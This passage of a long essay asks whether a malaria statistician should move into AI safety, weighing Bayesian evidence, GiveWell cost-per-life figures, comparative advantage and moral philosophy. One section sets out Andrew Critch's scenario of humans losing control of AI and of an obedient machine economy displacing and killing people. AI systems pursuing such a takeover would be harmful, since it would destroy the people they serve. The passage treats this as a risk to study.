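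She should leave applications until last and limit the share of her time they take. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records that one person spent 22 hours applying to MATS, including a coding assessment and a work test, and didn't get in. Many programmes ask similar questions, so the second application is quicker than the first. She should also choose programmes that match how prepared she is. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* groups fellowships by how prepared an applicant should be, and puts MATS in the most advanced group.

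A rejection should change her view of whether she is suited to this work much less than an offer would. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that she is suited to it, and a fellowship accepts 8% of suited applicants and 3% of unsuited ones (these figures are invented). One rejection should lower her confidence to about 49%, and five independent rejections should lower it to 43%. A single offer should raise it from 50% to 73%.

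Suppose she sends her project to a researcher who could use it, and who would ask for more from 40% of suitable people but only 10% of unsuitable ones. A request for more should raise her estimate that she is suitable from 50% to 80%, and not getting one should lower it to 40%. One informed reader's response can therefore be more informative than five fellowship rejections. Busy people leave good work unread, so she should send it to several researchers and ask each a specific question, such as whether the result would change anything they plan to do.

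Useful feedback comes from people who spend time or money on her work or risk their reputation for it, for example by correcting a mistake in detail, paying her for a trial, or passing the work to a colleague. Encouragement from friends requires none of these, and neither does praise from an organisation that aims to recruit people. Her own reaction is evidence too. If she keeps putting off a project she chose herself, she would probably do the same in a full-time job.

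Before she starts, she should write down what would make her stop. She could reasonably stop after three months if nobody could name a decision her work might affect and nobody who read the project wanted more. She should stop sooner if the only people interested would use it to build more powerful AI faster. Rejections alone shouldn't end the search, at least not in the first round. People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. That may be because stronger candidates are more likely to reapply.

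If she gets a clear sign of interest, such as a request for a second analysis, she could extend the test once, by three months, to answer a question the first round left open. She shouldn't extend it just because she came close, since a capable person could come close for years in a field with this many applicants.

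## What is the case for working on another valuable cause?

If the three-month search leads nowhere, the statistician will still have her malaria work. Rodriguez's November appeal treats such work as something people can return to once the danger from AI has passed. But some people who take the danger seriously have chosen to work on something else, and others doubt the danger is real. Whether or not it is wrong to choose a smaller good, both groups may have reasons to think another cause is the better choice for someone like her.

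### What modest good looks like in numbers

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, estimates what its recommended programmes cost for each life they save. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives these averages for the money it directed in 2022–2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements for young children | $3,500 |
| Seasonal medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who bring babies to be vaccinated | $4,500 |
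| Insecticide-treated nets | $5,500 |

GiveWell estimates that saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the location.

At these prices, a donor would have to give between $105,000 and $165,000 to avert as many deaths as the statistician does in three years. If the invented figure of 30 deaths is about right, she does as much good as someone who gives $35,000 to $55,000 a year. Few people could afford to give that much, but someone who gave $5,000 a year would still save about one life annually.

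In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd writes that a year working somewhere like the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. He compares the roughly $3,000 that can save a child's life through the best charities with the $1 million or more that British and American agencies will spend to save one. That ratio shows how much further money goes in poor countries, but it is weaker evidence about careers, because a worker's contribution also depends on who would otherwise have done the job.

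In its reporting year ending in January 2026, GiveWell directed $427 million to good causes. It estimates that the grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths will save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). More than four million young children still die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes.

### Does more money make one more worker more useful?

On 30 November 2026, the day Rodriguez published her appeal, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and its main funder promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. Of this, $2 billion is for malaria over two years and $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

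At $5,500 a life, $3.5 billion would save about 640,000 people. The real number will probably be lower, because some of the money will improve lives without saving them, and because the best opportunities get funded first. Reid accepts that more funding makes each additional dollar less effective.

An additional worker can do more good when a cause has more money to direct. Suppose a trial persuades a donor with $50 million to switch from a programme that saves a life for $6,000 to one that does it for $5,000. The donor's money then saves 10,000 people instead of about 8,300, so the trial saves about 1,700 more lives. If the donor has $100 million, the same trial saves about 3,300 more.

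The additional money would buy a little less than the first $50 million did. GiveWell funds programmes whose good per dollar exceeds a certain multiple of a fixed benchmark, and its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that it lowered the multiple from 8 to 6 this year. A grant that barely qualifies now does a quarter less good per dollar than one that barely qualified before. Even if every dollar of the doubled budget did a quarter less good, the trial would still be worth one and a half times as much.

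Hiring needs also support this case. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 in two years and is still hiring. Reid notes that the charities receiving the money also have to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can spend much more. Coefficient Giving expects the main question to be whether there are enough fundable plans and leaders who can carry them out. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, says research talent is also hard to find, although he sells advice to donors and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

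On the other hand, GiveWell still calls fundraising its "single most important lever". It estimates that it could spend at least $9 billion on malaria and more than $20 billion on other programmes over six years, far more than it has. If those estimates are right, it has already found more good programmes than it can pay for, and another donor might do more good than another analyst. A larger budget also attracts more applicants. If GiveWell's 41 additional researchers include someone who would have done the statistician's work equally well, the larger budget doesn't make it more valuable for her to do it.

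The new money probably raises the value of people who can find, test or run programmes, and slightly lowers the value of people who contribute by donating. GiveWell is paying for studies of newer ways to prevent and treat malaria, including their possible harms, to learn which to expand. The statistician can help with this testing because she designs similar studies, and she could ask the teams whether they are short of statisticians.

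She can't be sure the money will last. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described July's increase as a one-off surge, but four months later the grantmaker promised several times as much. More may come from the AI industry. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they'll give away 80% of their equity.

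### Skills that don't transfer

The most familiar reason to stay in a field is that you are already good at it. The statistician could use her knowledge of sampling and noise almost anywhere, but much of her value is specific to malaria. She knows which field sites keep reliable records and which officials will read a result before they buy nets, and she would lose most of this advantage if she changed fields.

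Economists call the general principle *comparative advantage*. People achieve most together when each takes the job in which they give up the least, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose there is one vacancy in malaria research and one in AI safety, and that the statistician and a young computer scientist would do this much good in each (in arbitrary units):

| | Malaria research | AI safety |
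|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 10 | 12 |
| Computer scientist | 2 | 11 |

She is better at both jobs, but together they do 21 units of good if she takes the malaria job and he takes the AI job, and only 14 if they swap. She should stay in malaria research because her advantage over him is much larger there.

In an older list, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, 80,000 Hours includes jobs it considers typically less valuable than its top recommendations for people who could succeed equally in either. It says these jobs could still be the best option for a substantial number of people, depending on fit. Somebody with 15 years in one profession will rarely do equally well in another.

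However, a large enough difference in importance can outweigh any difference in skill. If every unit of AI work were worth ten units of malaria work, keeping the statistician in malaria would produce 10 + 110 = 120 units of good, and having the two people swap jobs would produce 120 + 2 = 122. The totals are equal when AI work is worth eight times as much. If AI safety had room for both people, they should both go, because they would do 230 units of good there.

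So comparative advantage gives her a much better reason to stay if useful AI jobs are scarce. They seem scarce now, at least for newcomers, given MATS's low acceptance rate. But that reason would be weaker if there were a shortage of senior people who can work unsupervised and she could become one of them.

She also has to avoid counting the same weakness twice. Her estimate of 400 averted deaths from AI work already assumed that she would contribute a tenth as much as the average person in the field. If that tenth reflects how little of her experience transfers, she shouldn't reduce the 400 again for lack of experience, though she can ask whether a tenth was too generous.

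### Should everyone work on the same problem?

Even if AI is the most important problem, a community of people trying to do good might not want all its members to work on it. The first few people on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so later arrivals add less. The community could also be wrong about which problem matters most.

A simple model shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose the good done in a cause grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so that four times as many people do twice as much good. Suppose also that AI safety does twice as much good as global health with the same number of people. If 100 people all work on AI safety, they do 2 × √100 = 20 units of good. The best split is 80 people on AI safety and 20 on global health, which does 2 × √80 + √20, or about 22.4 units. That is about 12% more than if everyone worked on AI safety,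 even though the model assumes no doubt that AI safety is the more important cause.

Uncertainty about which cause matters most strengthens the case for spreading people across several. A community that keeps some people in each field can move others to join them if its views change, but expertise it has lost may take years to rebuild.

But a good split for a whole community doesn't tell one person which cause to choose, because that depends on what everyone else already works on. If 80 of the 100 people work on global health and 20 on AI, the next person in this model does about four times as much good in AI. Rich countries' overseas aid is a little under $200 billion a year, according to Todd, and tens of thousands of professionals already work on global health. Across the whole world, the portfolio argument may well favour more people in AI safety. It favours other causes only within a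 community that has already moved most of its people to AI, and only if nobody outside that community would do the work they left.

Effective altruists argued about this in 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI. It thought that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2030, that relatively few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence the laws and norms around it. It kept its older advice online and its non-AI jobs on the board, but raised the bar for adding new ones. It admitted that it would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI, and that those areas would become more neglected as a result. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good with their career should work on AI.

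People in global health objected, and one wrote a long reply. This critic found the announcement tone-deaf because it said almost nothing about the people whose work it seemed to sideline, many of whom doubt the value of AI safety work because of its sketchy record or because they expect AI to take much longer. The critic also thought that a site that helps readers compare causes and make up their own minds could bring more people into AI safety than one that has already decided for them. And since 80,000 Hours is one of the main ways people discover effective altruism, a narrower site might mean fewer newcomers for every cause.

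Another critic argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe in that timeline. The critic wanted a separate organisation for AI so that the original could survive, because no smaller project could quickly replace its 13 years of research and public trust.

The chief executive of 80,000 Hours apologised for the hurt, didn't want anyone in global health to feel bad about their work, and didn't expect the whole movement to make the same choice. But the chief executive said that the organisation exists to help solve the most pressing problems, and that recruiting people to effective altruism was never its purpose. In the chief executive's view, every option was a bet, including staying broad, since visitors might then leave without realising how urgent the organisation believes AI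 to be. Another staff member said that a second website was still possible, but that the organisation had to decide how to use the staff and the website it already had.

The critic welcomed the reply but wasn't fully persuaded, because 80,000 Hours brings a great many people into effective altruism, whatever its purpose, and it hadn't weighed the loss in its announcement.

An organisation that thinks one problem is by far the most urgent has good reason to specialise, and presenting itself as neutral would have been less honest. But if it specialises, other groups need to advise on the other causes. 80,000 Hours named a few smaller groups that advise on other careers and hoped that new ones would appear, which doesn't ensure that those careers will be covered. If it has no new advice for the statistician about careers in malaria research, that is because it stopped looking, and it isn't evidence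 that there are no good options.

### What if the warnings are wrong?

Someone who doubts that AI could end civilisation has a more direct reason to work on something else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that warnings that AI is about to threaten human survival are sincere but mistaken, and that they make sensible safety policy harder to achieve. In October 2026, they objected that the public debate allowed for only two possibilities: either the warnings are true or the people making them are lying for profit.

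Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution. They also agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, before Covid, an international report warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 or $2 per person a year. Governments never acted on most of the recommendations that at least 11 expert panels have made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar neglect in computer security, where cascading failures could bring down much of the internet.

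They think AI makes these existing dangers worse and that societies should respond by becoming more resilient. They object to calling AI-assisted bioweapons an "AI safety" problem that better-behaved models would solve. They also think predictions of extinction draw attention away from dangers supported by better evidence. Hacks by swarms of AI agents in summer 2026 attracted a few headlines, while an AI researcher who resigned and predicted extinction attracted far more.

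Someone can accept much of this and still choose AI safety, because even a small chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong may be enough to justify the choice. Suppose the statistician thinks her AI work would avert no deaths if they are right and an expected 400 if they are wrong. To prefer malaria research on this ground alone, she would have to be more than 92.5% confident that they are right, since 7.5% of 400 is 30, the number of deaths she expects malaria research to avert. Few people outside the field could justify that much confidence, given how many AI researchers disagree with them.

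The threshold falls quickly if she has other doubts. If she has already cut the 400 to 60 because the field's estimates look inflated, she needs only 50% confidence. She should also take seriously their claim that the warnings do harm. If true, it would count against campaigning about extinction, but not against, for example, measuring how quickly AI speeds up research.

Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has strong reason to consider pandemic preparedness as well as malaria. A statistician who understands infectious disease would need much less retraining for it than for AI. The work would be valuable whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because more capable AI could increase the danger of engineered pandemics.

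### Leaving AI safety for health technology

Andrew Critch believes the opposite about the risk, but he also chose to work mainly on something else. By 2024, six years after his advice to junior researchers, he was running a start-up that uses AI to help patients get diagnoses and care. He explains why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*.

He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first systems as capable as humans and go extinct as a result. He gave another 50% to a slower process he calls *industrial dehumanization*. On these figures, if humanity gets past the first danger, it still has about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of being killed off by the second.

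The slower process works roughly like this:

1. AI systems become able to do all human work, and they obey their owners.
2. Companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need to build and maintain more machines.
3. Competition moves resources into those industries and away from industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education.
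4. Eventually the machine economy no longer needs people as workers or customers, and its pollution, its use of resources or its wars kill them.

Making AI obedient wouldn't prevent this, because some of the people giving the orders wouldn't mind if it happened. Critch has talked to hundreds of AI developers and thinks between 1% and 10% of them are comfortable with machines replacing humanity. He wants industries that care for people to grow rich and influential enough to resist, partly by lobbying for rules that keep humans involved in the economy. Healthcare appeals to him partly because it raises a practical version of the alignment problem, in which an AI system has to look after patients while respecting their choices. He adds that better healthcare in America or China is unlikely to frighten the other country.

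Critch spends 1 to 1.5 days a week on the danger he considers nearer. He doesn't work on it full-time because he thinks it was much less neglected in 2024 than when he began in 2012, and that he is unusually good at anticipating problems five or more years ahead. He would also be glad to have helped people with their health even if humanity didn't survive.

The weak part of this case is the chain of steps between one company and human survival. The company has to succeed, the health industry has to gain political power and use it to keep people in the economy, and the rules it wins have to survive competition from countries that don't adopt them. A health company might just as easily spend its profits on replacing its own staff. Critch's own story about the environmentalists and their tree roots is a warning against chains like this. His explanation is much more detailed than theirs, but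 nobody has shown that a health start-up affects the risk.

His last reason is safer because it doesn't depend on the chain. If the start-up helps patients, it does good whatever happens to the economy. But that is an ordinary argument for health work, and a person should weigh it by the benefit to patients, without adding credit for helping humanity survive.

Little of Critch's indirect argument would apply to the statistician anyway. Donors and governments pay for most of the bed nets and vaccines she tests, and saving children in poor countries doesn't create a rich industry with an interest in keeping people alive. A more modest version might apply to her. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that AI has to be his central focus but that other things matter too, in themselves and because people need hope that good things can happen if they fight for them. He also helps raise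 money for Balsa Research, a small group that campaigns against a century-old American shipping law. Visible progress against malaria could encourage people in the same way, though it would be hard to measure how much this reduces the risk from AI.

### Would an AI catastrophe wipe out the gains?

A common objection to working on other causes is that the work is pointless if AI is about to kill everyone. The children a malaria trial is meant to help, for example, would not live to grow up.

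How much this matters depends on when the benefit arrives. Suppose a project will avert 100 deaths, but only from its tenth year, like a new vaccine that needs a decade of development. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe before then. The expected number of deaths averted falls to 80. If there is no catastrophe, AI might have solved the problem anyway, for instance by inventing a better vaccine sooner. If that happens half the time, the project makes a difference in only half of the remaining cases:

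$$100 \times (1 - 0.2) \times (1 - 0.5) = 40$$

Slow projects are therefore worth less, both because AI might go badly and because it might go well. Todd argues that an existential catastrophe would prevent any further progress against poverty and disease, and that the wealth from advanced AI would make these problems far easier to tackle.

Work that prevents deaths this year loses very little of its expected value to AI. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over the decade, the chance of a catastrophe within the next 12 months is about 2%, and there is almost no time for AI to replace bed nets. Nets that would otherwise avert 100 deaths this year would still avert about 99 on average, because the typical death would come halfway through the year, when the cumulative risk is only about 1%. GiveWell expects its largest grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027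 to 2029, to avert about 67,000 deaths, most of which would otherwise occur well before the tenth year.

The second discount may also be too steep for malaria. People already know how to prevent and treat the disease cheaply, yet it killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. The main shortages are money and health systems that reach the right children in time. Advanced AI might help with both, but people would still have to get new inventions to village clinics. Todd himself says that much greater wealth would not guarantee an end to global poverty. If AI had only a one-in-four chance of solving the problem anyway, the slow project would avert 60 deaths instead of 40.

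A child who survives malaria in 2027 but dies in an AI catastrophe in 2037 gains only ten years of life, so counting deaths understates the loss. If she would otherwise have gained 58 years, a 20% chance of catastrophe after ten years reduces her expected gain by about one-sixth, to about 48 years. Giving her a bed net is still far from pointless, and ten years of childhood are worth having in themselves.

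The statistician's own work falls somewhere in between. A trial can take several years, and a health ministry may take longer to act on the results. If she averted all 30 of the expected deaths in the tenth year, the two discounts would reduce the total to 12, and AI work would look about 33 times as good instead of 13. If she averted them within the next three years, the discounted total would be about 29. So the objection is a reason for her to change what she does within malaria research, as well as a reason to leave it. She could analyse how well this year's net campaigns are working, or help a ministry choose between two existing medicines, before joining a vaccine project that won't protect anyone until the late 2030s.

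## Is it wrong to choose a smaller good when a larger one is open to you?

Suppose the statistician became convinced that an AI job would do more good than her malaria trials, but stayed with the trials anyway. Her choice might be wrong, or merely less than the best. Philosophers have argued about which it is since the early 1970s, mostly using examples about money and rescues, but much of what they say also applies to work.

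### Singer's principle

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal as destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to help them. He wrote that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards away or in Bengal, or whether other people could help too.

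He also gave a more moderate version, which excuses us from helping if we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. He preferred the strong version and accepted its implication that we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. The only limit he allowed was practical, since people who wear themselves out achieve less.

Someone who designs perfume bottles would find this very demanding. The statistician already works full time against a great evil, so it is less clear what the principle requires of her. To work on reducing the risk from AI, she would have to give up saving children from malaria, and Pomona College's notes on the essay give another life as an example of a sacrifice of comparable importance. Read that way, the principle lets her keep working on malaria. But Theron Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, restates it so that it excuses us only if we would sacrifice something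 "nearly as morally significant". Thirty deaths are not nearly as bad as 400, so if she trusted those estimates, Pummer's wording would require her to switch to AI.

The pond is also a poor model for work that is very unlikely to succeed. A passer-by can plainly save the child, but it is a stretch to say that a person with one chance in 20 million of preventing extinction has it "in her power" to do so.

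Consequentialism avoids these problems of wording. It holds that the right act is the available one with the best consequences, or the best expected consequences when the outcome is uncertain. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, says that this view sets no limit on what morality can require and counts a person's own well-being no more than anyone else's. Most people believe instead that some sacrifices are *supererogatory*, meaning good but not required.

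### Two children in a collapsing building

If nobody has to make a great sacrifice, it might seem that those who do make one can spend it as they like. In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle that casts doubt on this. A building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both your arms, or save both at exactly the same cost. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses Horton's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

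1. You may save nobody, because losing your arms is too much to require.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other as well would cost you nothing more.
3. If one option is wrong and another is permissible, you ought to choose the permissible one.
4. So if you aren't going to save both children, you ought to save neither.

The conclusion is absurd, because a person who saves one child does more good than someone who keeps her arms and walks away. Yet each premise is plausible. Horton called this the *all or nothing problem*.

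Pummer's solution is that permissions can depend on what else you are going to do. Saving one child is wrong when you consider all three options, but given that you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. Similarly, a driver who has had three glasses of wine shouldn't be on the road, but if she insists on driving, she may take the quiet route. Taking it doesn't make her driving right, but that is no reason for her to avoid it.

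### Must an altruistic career be the best one?

The same reasoning applies to charity. In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer uses a common example in which $40,000 can either train a guide dog for one blind American or help two thousand blind people. He assumes that you needn't give the money to anybody, but argues that it would often be wrong to give it to the charity that does less good.

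In *Effective Altruism for Everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) derive a general principle from such cases, which they call Costless Good. According to this principle, it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one good when you could make the same sacrifice for a greater one. They admit that this is controversial and offer a less controversial substitute.

If the principle is right, it covers some choices of work. Suppose a graduate has offers from a bank and two charities. The charities would pay her the same, ask for the same hours and suit her equally well, but she would avert 10 deaths at the first and 100 at the second. She may be free to choose the bank. But if she chooses the first charity, she makes the same sacrifice as she would at the second and leaves 90 more people to die, for no benefit to herself. On Pummer's account, she ought to choose the second charity or the bank. If for some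 reason she won't choose the second charity, she may still choose the first, and nobody should tell her that taking the bank job would be just as good.

People who give their careers to altruism may have to choose the most effective option, but only when it requires no greater sacrifice from them. This duty is conditional on their decision to make the sacrifice at all.

Thomas Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to Be Effective Altruists*, doubts that examples about rescues can support even this much. On his view, any conclusion they established would cover only people who have a claim on our help, which leaves out many good deeds, and it might not always favour the greater number. This could matter a great deal to the statistician's choice. If she has one chance in 20 million of preventing extinction, she reduces each living person's risk by one in 20 million, while better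 nets might reduce a particular child's risk of dying by one in 1,000 (an invented figure). Someone who compares these claims one at a time, without adding them up, will think the child's is far stronger.

### When the larger good costs more or is less certain

Horton's puzzle depends on the rescuer losing her arms whether she saves one child or both. In a summary of a talk, Kerah Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that the rescuer is entitled to refuse only because of her interest in keeping her arms, so once she runs into the building she has no excuse for leaving the second child.

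If saving both children would also blind you, it would no longer seem wrong to save only one. If it would only bruise your knee, saving only one would still seem wrong. The extra sacrifice has to be large enough to excuse you from doing the extra good. If the statistician moved to AI, she might take a pay cut, face a year of rejections and lose a group of colleagues she likes. Those are real losses, but they would be a poor excuse for letting another 370 people die if she were sure she could save them.

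She isn't sure, and uncertainty changes the puzzle more than sacrifice does. Suppose that by losing your arms you could either save one child for certain or have one chance in 1,000 of saving 2,000 children. The long shot saves two children on average. A consequentialist who maximises expected value will say that you must take it if you give up your arms at all. Few other people would say you did wrong by saving the one child. Our reaction to Horton's case therefore gives little support to a duty to choose long shots, and anyone who believes in such a duty has to defend expected value separately.

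The cases also differ in who could complain. Saving both children includes saving the one you would have saved anyway, so neither child has a complaint. If the statistician leaves malaria research, the people who die as a result are not the ones she hopes to save, so she would have to justify the move to them. This doesn't settle the matter, because Horton and Pummer also think it wrong to give up an arm to save one stranger when you could save five others instead.

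Some goods may also be too different to rank. Gianfranco Pellegrino (2017) discusses Pummer's remark that there may be no single best charity, only an "upper set" of charities. Pellegrino thinks this is a problem for effective altruism's aim of doing the most good, but it gives someone choosing a career more freedom. If malaria research and AI safety both belong to the upper set, a conditional duty rules out training guide dogs but lets her choose either of the two.

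### George and the weapons laboratory

So far, a person's own life has counted only as something they might sacrifice to do more good. Bernard Williams (1973) thought this view left something out. In his half of *Utilitarianism*, a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he criticized utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism concerned with happiness.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

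A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams traces this verdict to *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for what the more zealous chemist does in his place.

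A utilitarian might add George's misery to the calculation to reach a more comfortable answer. Williams thinks this is confused. If taking the job is right, George's bad feelings come from a mistake, and a utilitarian has little reason to give them weight. More importantly, George's horror expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he doesn't regard it as an unpleasant experience to be traded against a salary. He could treat it as a mere side effect only if he stopped taking that belief seriously.

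Williams also argues that people build their lives around commitments to a person, a cause or a career. They can't treat these as one source of satisfaction among many, to be dropped whenever other people's plans change the total. Demanding this of George would cut him off from the convictions he acts on, and so would be "an attack on his integrity". Williams concludes that George would be wrong to take the job.

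Consequentialists can reply that the people whom the weapons might kill have commitments too, and would lose all of them. It is hard to see why George's should count for more just because he is the one deciding. Williams doesn't think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, a captain is about to have 20 captives shot but will free 19 of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He gives no formula for telling Jim's case from George's, so if the stakes in a real case are very high, his argument may not be enough to justify choosing the smaller good.

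George is in much the same position as a researcher who is told to join a reckless AI company because someone worse will otherwise get the job. The statistician is uneasy about working for an AI company. On Williams's view, she should ask what her unease is about and whether she still agrees with it on reflection, instead of subtracting it from the total good as a personal burden.

The argument gives her less support for refusing to leave malaria research, because nobody is asking her to do something she thinks wrong. How much it helps depends on what she is committed to. If she has built her life around malaria and the people she works with, a demand to drop it because of a calculation is the kind Williams objects to. If she went into malaria research because she wanted fewer people to die, moving to AI might be a way of keeping her commitment. Williams also says that a project can be what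 one *section* of a life is about, so she could have been entirely serious about malaria for 15 years and still move on.

### Who wants to be a saint?

Susan Wolf begins *Moral Saints* (1982) by saying she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints, meaning people whose every action is as morally good as possible. She doesn't think it would be particularly rational, good or desirable to try to become one. Ted Sider's student handout, *Wolf on Moral Saints*, calls her first criticism "crowding out", because someone with all the moral virtues to an extreme degree would have little room for nonmoral ones. For example, somebody who spends every spare hour helping the poor has no time to learn the oboe or become a good cook.

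In *Saints*, Robert Adams (1984) answers that real saints aren't like this. Saint Francis was eccentric rather than lacking in individuality, Gandhi was very truthful rather than very nice, which offended people, and saints in general have an exceptional capacity for joy. Adams may be right about the saints we remember, but we remember them partly because they were interesting.

A consequentialist can accept much of Wolf's description. People need rest and pleasure to work well, and a world full of exhausted altruists might be miserable, so the best policy will leave some time for playing the oboe. But this argument permits music only because it is useful, and Wolf thinks there are other reasons to play it. The consequentialist can also point out that morality may require an unattractive life. Wolf would reply that a person can reasonably decide not to be as morally good as possible.

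Her argument gives the statistician a reason to keep her evenings free, and perhaps to turn down a job that would take them up. It doesn't help her choose between two altruistic jobs with similar hours, because either would leave her time to play the oboe.

### How much extra weight may you give yourself?

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982 and revised in 1994, tries to make the permission more exact. Each person may give her own interests some fixed multiple, *M*, of the weight that an impartial observer would give them. She may then choose a smaller good if:

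$$\text{good lost to the world} \le M \times \text{cost to her of the better option}$$

If *M* is 10, for example, she may refuse to give up one year of her own life when doing so would add nine years to other people's, but not when it would add 11.

On the original estimates, the statistician's AI work would save about 15,500 more years of life than her malaria work. If moving would be as bad for her as losing two years of her life, she would need an *M* of about 7,700 to be permitted to stay. But an *M* that large would also permit her to refuse to give up one year of her life to save nearly 180 strangers with 43 years left each, which is very hard to defend. If she lowers her estimate for AI work from 400 deaths averted to 45, the difference shrinks to about 195 years and an *M* of 100 is enough. Scheffler's permission therefore justifies staying if the two goods are fairly close, but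 does little to justify it if she really believes the estimate of 400.

The statistician may have another way to use Scheffler's permission. Jonathan Bennett points out in *Two Departures from Consequentialism* (1989) that it covers everything a person naturally cares about, including somebody else's welfare. If she cares especially about the children in her trials, she could give their lives extra weight, but she would need to count them a little over 13 times as heavily as the people she might save from AI. Most parents would give their own children more weight than that, but hardly anyone thinks a scientist may do the same for the subjects of her research.

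Kagan argues that Scheffler and two other philosophers, David Heyd and Thomas Nagel, fail to justify such permissions. Scheffler's reason is that people naturally see the world from their own point of view, and morality should acknowledge this. Kagan objects that this explains why sacrifices are hard but doesn't show that we may refuse to make them. He adds that if a person's own interests count for more, it is unclear why she may let strangers suffer for her benefit but may not harm them. This second objection is serious because a large enough *M* would allow her to kill a rich uncle for his money. Scheffler could add a rule against harming people, but he would then have to justify it.

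Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) tries to repair the permission to favour our own projects by dropping the fixed proportion between what we give up and what others gain.

### If she doubts her fit

None of these views requires the statistician to take a job she would do badly. A consequentialist compares only the options open to her, and taking a post that somebody better would otherwise fill adds little to the total good. Pummer's duty applies only to a greater good that she could bring about. If she is a poor fit for AI risk work, malaria research may be the larger good, and she would then need no excuse for choosing it.

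But she doesn't know whether her fit is poor, and it would be too convenient to leave the question there. Williams asks in passing how far a utilitarian has to go to look for ways to do more good, but sets the question aside. She would give up little by doing the three-month search, since she would keep her job throughout, and she wouldn't have to betray a commitment or be a saint to do it. If she thinks there is a real chance of finding something, it would be hard to refuse the search on any of the grounds above.

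If she looks carefully, finds nothing and stays, even a strict consequentialist needn't blame her. Williams notes that under such a theory a person can do the wrong thing through ignorance that isn't her fault. It might turn out in 2035 that an AI regulator badly needed her in 2027. She would then have missed the best option while doing as well as anyone could with what she knew.

The views give different answers if her search succeeds. Suppose a regulator wants to hire her, she would be good at the job, and she expects it to avert several times as many deaths as malaria research, even after discounting the optimistic guesses. A consequentialist will say that she must go. Pummer's account leads to the same conclusion if the new job requires no more sacrifice from her than the old one, and if she accepts that a larger expected good is a greater good. Scheffler would ask what she would lose,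 and Williams would ask whether she could give up malaria research without acting against her own convictions. Wolf could agree that moving is morally better and still think that she might reasonably stay.

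## How can someone working elsewhere stay ready to act?

If the statistician finishes her three-month search in spring 2027, finds nothing suitable and goes back to malaria research, she will have learned only about the jobs that existed while she was looking. New ones can appear quickly. In September 2026, Scott Alexander listed several in *Open Thread 451* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was founding an institute that aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians for AI safety research by January. Coefficient Giving wanted people to start new organisations and offered up to $20 million to build one at scale. The phrase "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" appears on its website for the scheme, *Project Tailwind*.

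Someone who already knew the field could have applied that week, while someone new to it might have needed until January to decide whether to apply. The statistician could spend part of each week preparing for openings like these, but that would take time from malaria research. And if the danger is close enough, it may be too late to prepare.

### The case for preparing first

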